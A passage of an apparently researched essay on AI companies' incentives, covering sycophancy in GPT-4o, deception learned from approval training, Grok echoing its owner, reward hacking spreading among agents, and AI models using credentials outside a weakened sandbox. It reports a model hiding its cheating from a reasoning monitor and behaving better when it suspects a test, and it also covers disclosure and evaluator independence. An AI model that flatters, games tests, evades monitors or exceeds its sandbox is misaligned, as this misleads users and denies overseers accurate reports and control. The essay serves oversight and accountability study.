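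The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The harms are relative increases, mostly from a low base. The table converts the main harms into numbers of messages.

| Job | Best win rate against the untrained model | Headline harm | Messages flagged per 1,024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
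| Sales | 56.3% (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 14.0% more misrepresentation (Llama, text feedback) | 23 → 27 |
| Elections | 54.9% (Llama, text feedback) | 22.3% more disinformation (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 58 → 71 |
| Social media | 57.5% (Qwen, text feedback) | 188.6% more disinformation (Qwen, text feedback) | 17 → 49 |

The headline figures for sales and elections pair a gain from one trained model with a harm from another. The results are similar when both figures come from the same model. Llama trained with text feedback gained 5.9 points in sales while misrepresentation rose 14.0%, and 4.9 points in votes while disinformation rose 26.2%.

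Many of the falsehoods were small. One pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. A post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

A more serious weakness is that the harms don't always appear. When Llama was trained with text feedback, its disinformation on social media fell by 29%, even as its posts became more popular. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described by traits such as age and income instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still rose, by 18% and 19% on average, but the average increase in election disinformation disappeared, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Training for approval can make a model more deceptive, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the audience.

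Simulated audiences are useful for showing what persuades people who cannot check the facts. El and Zou tested some of Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. But these people never received the product. A real customer who orders a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it, write an angry review and shop elsewhere next time. The experiment leaves this out, so it cannot show whether deception stays profitable. It may be more realistic for markets where AI assistants shop for people, since the buyers there would also be AI models.

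*Moloch's Bargain* is also weaker evidence about competition than its title suggests, because El and Zou never varied the number of sellers. A monopolist that wanted to sell more watch cases could train its model in the same way and get the same made-up claim about silicone. The experiment supports the claim that rewarding approval can produce deception, and companies of any size have reason to reward approval.

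Developers can choose to restrict such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election material. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A much larger example came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised almost anything. It told one user, who was joking, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

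The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The tests a model had to pass before release did not include one for flattery. The users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements looked good.

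Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the winning version, which staff called HH, stood out among several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone complained that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for flattery in 2022.

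Sources disagree about how much of this was a plain mistake. Interconnects treats the update as a case study of a slightly broken model. In support of that view, OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged flattery, and the release embarrassed the company. An essay on jasmi.news instead sees a conflict between safety and product goals. It points out that OpenAI could make the model less obsequious and soon did, so the company was not struggling with a model it couldn't control.

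Each explanation fits part of the story. HH looks like an error, because OpenAI got something it had said it didn't want. OpenAI's next decision, to go back to a version from March, looks less like one. Altman had in effect described that version as too flattering too, but OpenAI chose it because an older one would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. This is close to Korinek and Balwit's second version of Mark, the developer who learns that his system is harming people and carries on.

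The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have fallen ill without a chatbot, but they are a reason to take flattery seriously. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions.

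In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He also said that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This is good evidence that competition discourages caution, though a monopolist that relied on subscriptions would also want more daily users. Concentrated ownership explains very little here, since a non-profit controlled OpenAI when it released HH.

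### Do users want to be flattered?

If people prefer flattery, every company that sells chatbots has a reason to supply it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

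In one of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who had talked to the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a more direct test of demand, in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

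*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found much less to worry about. In the study, 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings, such as investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Before consulting a chatbot, each person said which way they were leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported that leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from their first inclination by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, probably because it also told them things they hadn't considered. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82% expected the opposite result.

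Some participants used a chatbot instructed to flatter even more. They found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models from eight companies. All favoured the user's side, but flattery had not risen significantly since 2024.

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with no flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount with a larger one. People may like a certain amount of flattery and dislike more, and companies may already supply roughly that amount. This would also explain why the public turned against HH so quickly. The subject probably matters too, since someone who has just argued with a sister wants support more than someone choosing between shares and bonds. This evidence suggests that market demand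 sustains some flattery but doesn't increase it without limit.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

The strong opinions of a developer's owner may affect a model's answers, as with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a concern Musk often raises, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

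A developer can change a chatbot this way without any training, by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, so Musk had only partial control over his chatbot's politics.

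Other incidents are harder to attribute to Musk. In February 2025 the system prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. The essay on jasmi.news cites this as an example of a model aligned with its owner but not with its users. Musk has talked about the subject, but it seems unlikely that he wanted it in answers about baseball. According to Fortune (2025), it was unclear whether Musk was behind xAI's changes to the prompt that July.

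When asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on the conflict, though it had not been instructed to, and then answered "Israel". The programmer Simon Willison published the record of its reasoning, which included the remark that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence". The system prompt had asked for sources representing all sides. The likeliest explanation, which The Decoder attributes to Willison, is that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. Willison (2025) recorded that xAI then changed the prompt to tell Grok to give its own reasoned view.

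Concentrated ownership explains Grok's politics better than competition does. An answer changed overnight because Musk complained, which is a sign of personal power. In a company with many owners, he would at least have had to persuade the others. Competition explains some of it, since Musk advertised Grok as less liberal than its rivals and some customers surely wanted that. Error also played a part, since neither the baseball answers nor the search for Musk's posts served him well. Grok mostly supports the worry that AI will obey a few people. But Musk could not move a third of the answers in the direction he wanted, so he has not fully achieved direct alignment either.

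Grok is probably not typical, because Musk announces the changes he wants, while a more discreet owner could alter a system prompt without anyone outside the company noticing.

### Sponsors and makers

Advertising gives any owner a reason to steer users. Sergey Brin and Larry Page warned in 1998, when they were students building Google, that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over the people searching. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that they would not influence its answers. At about the same time, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads.

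Sponsorship inside a chatbot's answer is harder to spot than an advertisement beside it. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues ran an experiment with 179 people and a chatbot that could embed product recommendations in its replies. Participants struggled to notice the advertising and preferred the replies that contained it. Customers who don't notice a bias can't respond to it by switching chatbots, however many competitors there are. An outside tester can detect it more reliably by asking the same shopping question thousands of times, with and without a sponsor in the system prompt, and counting how often the recommendation changes.

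Testers have used a similar method to check whether models favour the companies that made them. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a post about whether today's kind of AI would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, and varied which company the post tagged. A model that favoured its maker would give a higher probability when the post tagged that company. Two of OpenAI's GPT models gave the same estimate whether or not the post tagged OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google, the opposite of favouritism. However, *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators more than controversies about others.

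A model's bias toward its developer could be deliberate or accidental. An accidental bias could arise because developers train a model on documents about who made it and why, and those documents naturally portray the company favorably. Grok's search for Musk's posts suggests that a model can tie its answers to its owner's views without anyone asking it to. Testing successive versions would help distinguish the two explanations, since a company that learns of an accidental bias and leaves it in place is choosing to keep it.

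Developers turn to advertising partly because they need money to keep up with their rivals. But competition also limits advertising, because users annoyed by ads can switch to a rival without them. A company that dominated the market could let sponsors influence its model's answers and lose few customers.

### Cheating for a high score

Flattery and sponsored answers can earn a company money, but reward hacking usually harms the company too. It is also the most direct way that hurried development can lead to AI that obeys nobody. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking for himself, made this argument in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026.

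In the version that Christiano and Wiblin published, he argues that today's training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A penalty falls only on the cheating that a grader catches, so training can leave the rest untouched or even strengthen it. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, a monitor read a model's written reasoning and lowered its score for signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

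Christiano thinks none of the available remedies is reliable yet. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%. He hopes the real figure is much lower, and says any such number is a subjective opinion. He thinks the break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would.

The argument helps to answer the objection that owners want obedient machines. They do, but they train models to do well on whatever they measure. Careful grading takes time and expert labour, while an automatic test costs almost nothing, so a developer in a hurry will rely on the test. It is uncertain whether models that cheat on particular tasks develop a lasting aim of getting high scores by any means. For example, a model that cheats on a programming test may not cheat when it books a flight.

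*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads when AI agents work in teams. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited special tricks to pass the test and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete, so an honest agent had to fail or complain.

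When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs left it out.

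When agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of them cheated. When an AI reviewer had judged the code and rejected the cheat in nearly every case, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, but they also saw a working method in the record, which would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

Honest agents' warnings worked much better before the system had labelled the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

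The cheating did not spread to every model, and it mostly stayed within the conversation where it began. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, even though the new record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, only slightly above that 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

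The experiment has nothing to do with the concentration of wealth and power, since no agent was richer or more powerful than its teammates. It bears more on enforcement, though only as an analogy. Every agent could see the written rule, but what the system accepted mattered more, much as staff may ignore a code of conduct if the people who break it get the bonuses. Vaid compares the agents with people, who break rules more readily after seeing others do so. But the models learned from human writing, so their resemblance to us is not independent evidence about how we behave. Unlike people, the agents also had no careers or reputations to lose.

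*The 'Bad Parent' Problem* claims that AI will copy the dishonest strategies that visibly work in human society. Agents did copy what visibly worked, but they copied it from a file in front of them and hardly passed the habit on to a fresh agent that had only their notes. So widespread, successful dishonesty in a society would not necessarily make AI dishonest this way, but a company could produce a good deal of cheating within an afternoon if it let a lax automatic check approve its agents' work.

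### What customers will pay for

Companies that buy AI to write software have no use for code that only pretends to work, so developers have a strong financial incentive to build models that write working code. According to Interconnects, many programmers considered Anthropic's Claude 3.7 worse than the earlier Claude 3.5 because it made things up and behaved oddly. Losing customers to an older model gives a developer a clear commercial signal that something is wrong with the new one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, and not because it flattered them more. Even the HH episode supports this view to some extent, since users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the version within three days, although it had passed the company's own checks.

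Some safety tests also show large improvements. In November 2026 Anthropic reported tests of its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. Anthropic is one of the fastest-growing companies in the industry, so this improvement suggests that commercial pressure does not always make models less obedient.

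Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test. A fall in incidents at customers' companies would be stronger evidence, provided that customers noticed the incidents and somebody published the count.

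## Does fraud or misreporting hide how safe AI is?

Developers usually fix a fault in an AI model after somebody reports it to them. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within three days because users complained. When reports are false or leave out bad results, faults last longer and do more damage.

Suppose a model leaks a customer's password once in a million tasks, and the developer starts work on a repair after 20 reports. The work starts after 20 leaks if customers report every one, but after 80 if they report only a quarter of them.

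The damage also depends on whom a false report misleads. A developer that hides a bad test result from the public still knows about the problem and can fix it. It may still achieve direct alignment, but customers and regulators lose their chance to object. If the test is faulty, or staff hide bad results from their managers, the developer may lose control of a system it believes to be safe.

Fraud, selective disclosure and honest error can all delay a safety repair by the same amount, but they need different remedies. The threat of prison may deter a company from inventing test results, but it doesn't help with a mistake that nobody in the company has noticed, which takes a second measurement to find. Selective disclosure is harder to punish than fraud because every published sentence may be true. The best remedy for it is a rule, set before the tests, that specifies which results the company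 must publish.

### Estimating fraud that nobody caught

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American accounting firms, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose fraud ruined both companies. Andersen's other clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts, and investors and journalists were suspicious too.

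Suppose that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If the extra scrutiny exposes fraud at 9% of them, while ordinary scrutiny exposes it at 3% of other companies, then ordinary scrutiny misses at least two frauds for every one it catches. The share of frauds detected in normal times is at most

(rate exposed at other companies) / (rate exposed at Andersen's former clients)

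Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. This is an upper bound, because even the extra scrutiny behind the estimate must have missed some. They also estimate that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

The method fails if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, as Enron might suggest. Eisenberg and Macey's *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004) found that Andersen's clients had corrected their published accounts about as often as other large auditors' clients, which supports the assumption that they were not. The estimate has also changed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales's draft *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2014) estimated that a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven companies committed fraud.

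Misreporting, which can include honest mistakes, is more common than fraud. Starling Insights' *How Common is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) reports researchers' estimate that 41% of listed companies materially misstate their accounts, about four times the share that commit fraud.

None of this measures how many claims about AI safety are false. But a short list of known frauds is poor evidence that fraud is rare, even where there are professional auditors, a regulator that can demand documents and investors who profit by exposing fraud. FTX faced fewer of these checks and hid its missing deposits until customers asked for their money. Claims about unreleased AI models get even less scrutiny, so a larger share of false ones could go unnoticed. Claims about released models are easier to check because any customer can try them.

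### Checkers who depend on the people they check

Auditors can hide problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many polluting factories to commission an environmental audit each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the randomly assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

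Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants in the reformed group then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

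Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their employers' incentives mattered more than their personal honesty. But the experiment introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat visits together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Many auditors in Gujarat were competing for the plants' business, so the trouble there didn't come from concentrated power. Competition may have made the auditors less honest, as it seems to have done among garages in New York State. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages there. Garages with more competitors passed cars more often and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The state restricted prices, so garages could attract customers more easily with leniency than with discounts.

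Credit ratings may follow the same pattern. Companies that sell bonds pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that the two older agencies gave more generous ratings in industries where Fitch had gained more of the market, and that their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) allowed for other differences between industries and found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. The evidence from the garages is stronger, though it is also a correlation.

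A society could spread its wealth very evenly and still have dishonest inspectors if the people they inspect can choose their inspector. A single inspector whom every driver had to use would not have risked losing customers by being strict. This weakens any argument that blames concentration for misreporting in general.

### Anthropic's report and METR's review

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold, which the company reaches when AI lets it make two years' worth of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. Anthropic itself estimates the speed-up, and that estimate affects when these safeguards are due.

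Anthropic publishes its reasoning in periodic risk reports, which METR has reviewed several times. METR (2026) concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claims about the risk from automated research. METR's objections concerned weak evidence rather than deception. The report relied heavily on a survey of Anthropic's own staff, which 16 people answered (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR also objected to how Anthropic framed the questions, and pointed to earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

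In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also received a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

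In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The public statement looks like selective disclosure. A speed-up of 1.97 is below 2, so the statement could have been accurate, but it left out how unsure the company was and how close it was to its own limit. There is no evidence of fraud. Anthropic gave METR the document that revealed the difference, and according to the private version, the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

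Even so, METR's correction came 12 weeks after the August report. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old speed, it made as much progress in those 12 weeks as it would previously have made in nearly six months. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

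The August report also disclosed an honest error. Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A company trying to look safe could have kept quiet about the gap. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming, assuming it isn't silently omitting the worst.

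### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its review of the August report. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, training data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

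Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been removed, and it warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

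Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in full by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

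That is a reasonable argument about a race. In Gan's model, racing ends if all laboratories publish their findings at the same time, but a laboratory that published alone would mostly help its rivals. However, the same redactions would also suit a company that only wanted to protect its lead.

Anthropic's redactions have already made one dispute impossible for outsiders to settle. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the published test scores might show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, because one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run that produced a one-off jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied, in Rodriguez's account, that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. Both could be right, and checking would require the redacted evidence.

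thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report of about 100 pages. A confidential reading by officials would answer Anthropic's worry about competitors, provided the officials kept the secret.

### Broken promises and flattering scores

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a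 trained model.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its models well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but outsiders can't tell which of the silent companies are careful, and a careless company has no reason to reveal its poor security.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Nobody showed that the tests were false or missing, so this was a case of late disclosure.

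Anthropic changed a promise before it came due. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time it built a model that needed the third. It released such a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the fourth level still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests included in the original promise. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current version did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. The main list of changes didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

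Changing a policy isn't fraud unless the company never meant to keep it, and a company may learn that an early promise was unwise. But outsiders can't rely much on promises that a company can change without saying so.

Companies can also mislead people with benchmarks without lying. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers, which put it in second place. Meta mentioned in the announcement that this was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta said that it experiments with many custom versions and denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a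 little bit".

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on LMArena before launching Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said that its published policy let any developer test models privately.

Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score can exaggerate how good the model is, even if every result is genuine. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good models, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the models' true level.

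Meta's scores measured ability rather than safety, but a developer can report safety results just as selectively. It can run ten versions of a test for deception and publish the one in which its model behaved best. Repeating the test on the released model would expose this, which is how LMArena's users corrected Maverick's rank within days. But outsiders can't repeat tests on models used only inside a company.

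### Employees who speak out

Staff often know about a problem long before any outsider does. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the main financial regulator 7%.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Vox revealed that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the agreements.

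The clause could have suppressed a good deal of information even if the company never enforced it, because employees only had to believe that it might. It also shows how a company's rising value can help keep employees quiet, since they stand to lose more money by speaking out as their shares become more valuable.

OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. He had sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI denied that raising the concern led to his departure and disputed many of his claims. It had accused him of leaking information, but he said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for comment. It isn't clear from the public evidence who was right.

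Not every company silences its critics. Researchers who still worked at Anthropic openly supported Jacob Coxon's public warning about the company. After the row over its exit agreements, OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy. It was the only one of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index to have done so.

### Who chooses the evaluators?

AI companies mostly decide who examines them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish on 5 October 2026. The month before, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions,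 but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over full reports and only removed confidential information.

OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting. The researchers said the edits did not change their main conclusions.

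On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees get company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can demand redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to them. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

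METR had begun its study of Anthropic's acceleration earlier, under the broader right to redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was subject to an even weaker arrangement in October, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A report can therefore be sound despite a bad contract, but outsiders never hear about the reviews that a company blocks.

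Money is less of a problem in AI evaluation than it was in Gujarat. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free access to models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it.

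Concentration matters because an evaluator that offends an AI company can lose access to it. A Gujarati auditor who offended one factory could still approach hundreds of others, but an evaluator of the most capable AI has only about five companies to work with, and if two of them shut it out, it loses much of its reason to exist. The companies also depend on evaluators, because a favourable report from METR is worth more to them than one from an unknown consultancy. METR also published an awkward finding about Anthropic weeks before the company's shares went on sale.

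### The Gujarat rules applied to AI

The table compares the two Gujarat systems with METR's position at Anthropic.

| | Old Gujarat system | Reformed Gujarat system | METR at Anthropic since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Donors, while Anthropic supplies access and equipment |
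| Who checks the checker | Hardly anyone | Engineers who repeat some measurements | Critics, using the evidence that Anthropic lets METR publish |

A central pool of money to pay evaluators would be the easiest part to copy. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure would have raised almost $10 million in the third quarter of 2026. But the pool's rules would have to guarantee evaluators access to internal models as well as wages, because even evaluators with secure salaries can do little if the company can refuse them that access.

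Choosing evaluators at random would be harder, because there are so few of them. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic down also changed several times as it learned more, so a new team chosen by lottery each year might understand less than one that stayed. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, and one measure under discussion would stop anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An outside body could instead pick each company's evaluator from an approved list and change the evaluator every few years. This would be more predictable than a lottery, but the company still wouldn't choose its own evaluator.

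Repeat checks look more promising. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on a saved copy of the same model, which would cost less than sending engineers back up a chimney to repeat their measurements. It could also read the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions. That would have helped with the argument between Ord and Shlegeris without revealing Anthropic's methods to its competitors.

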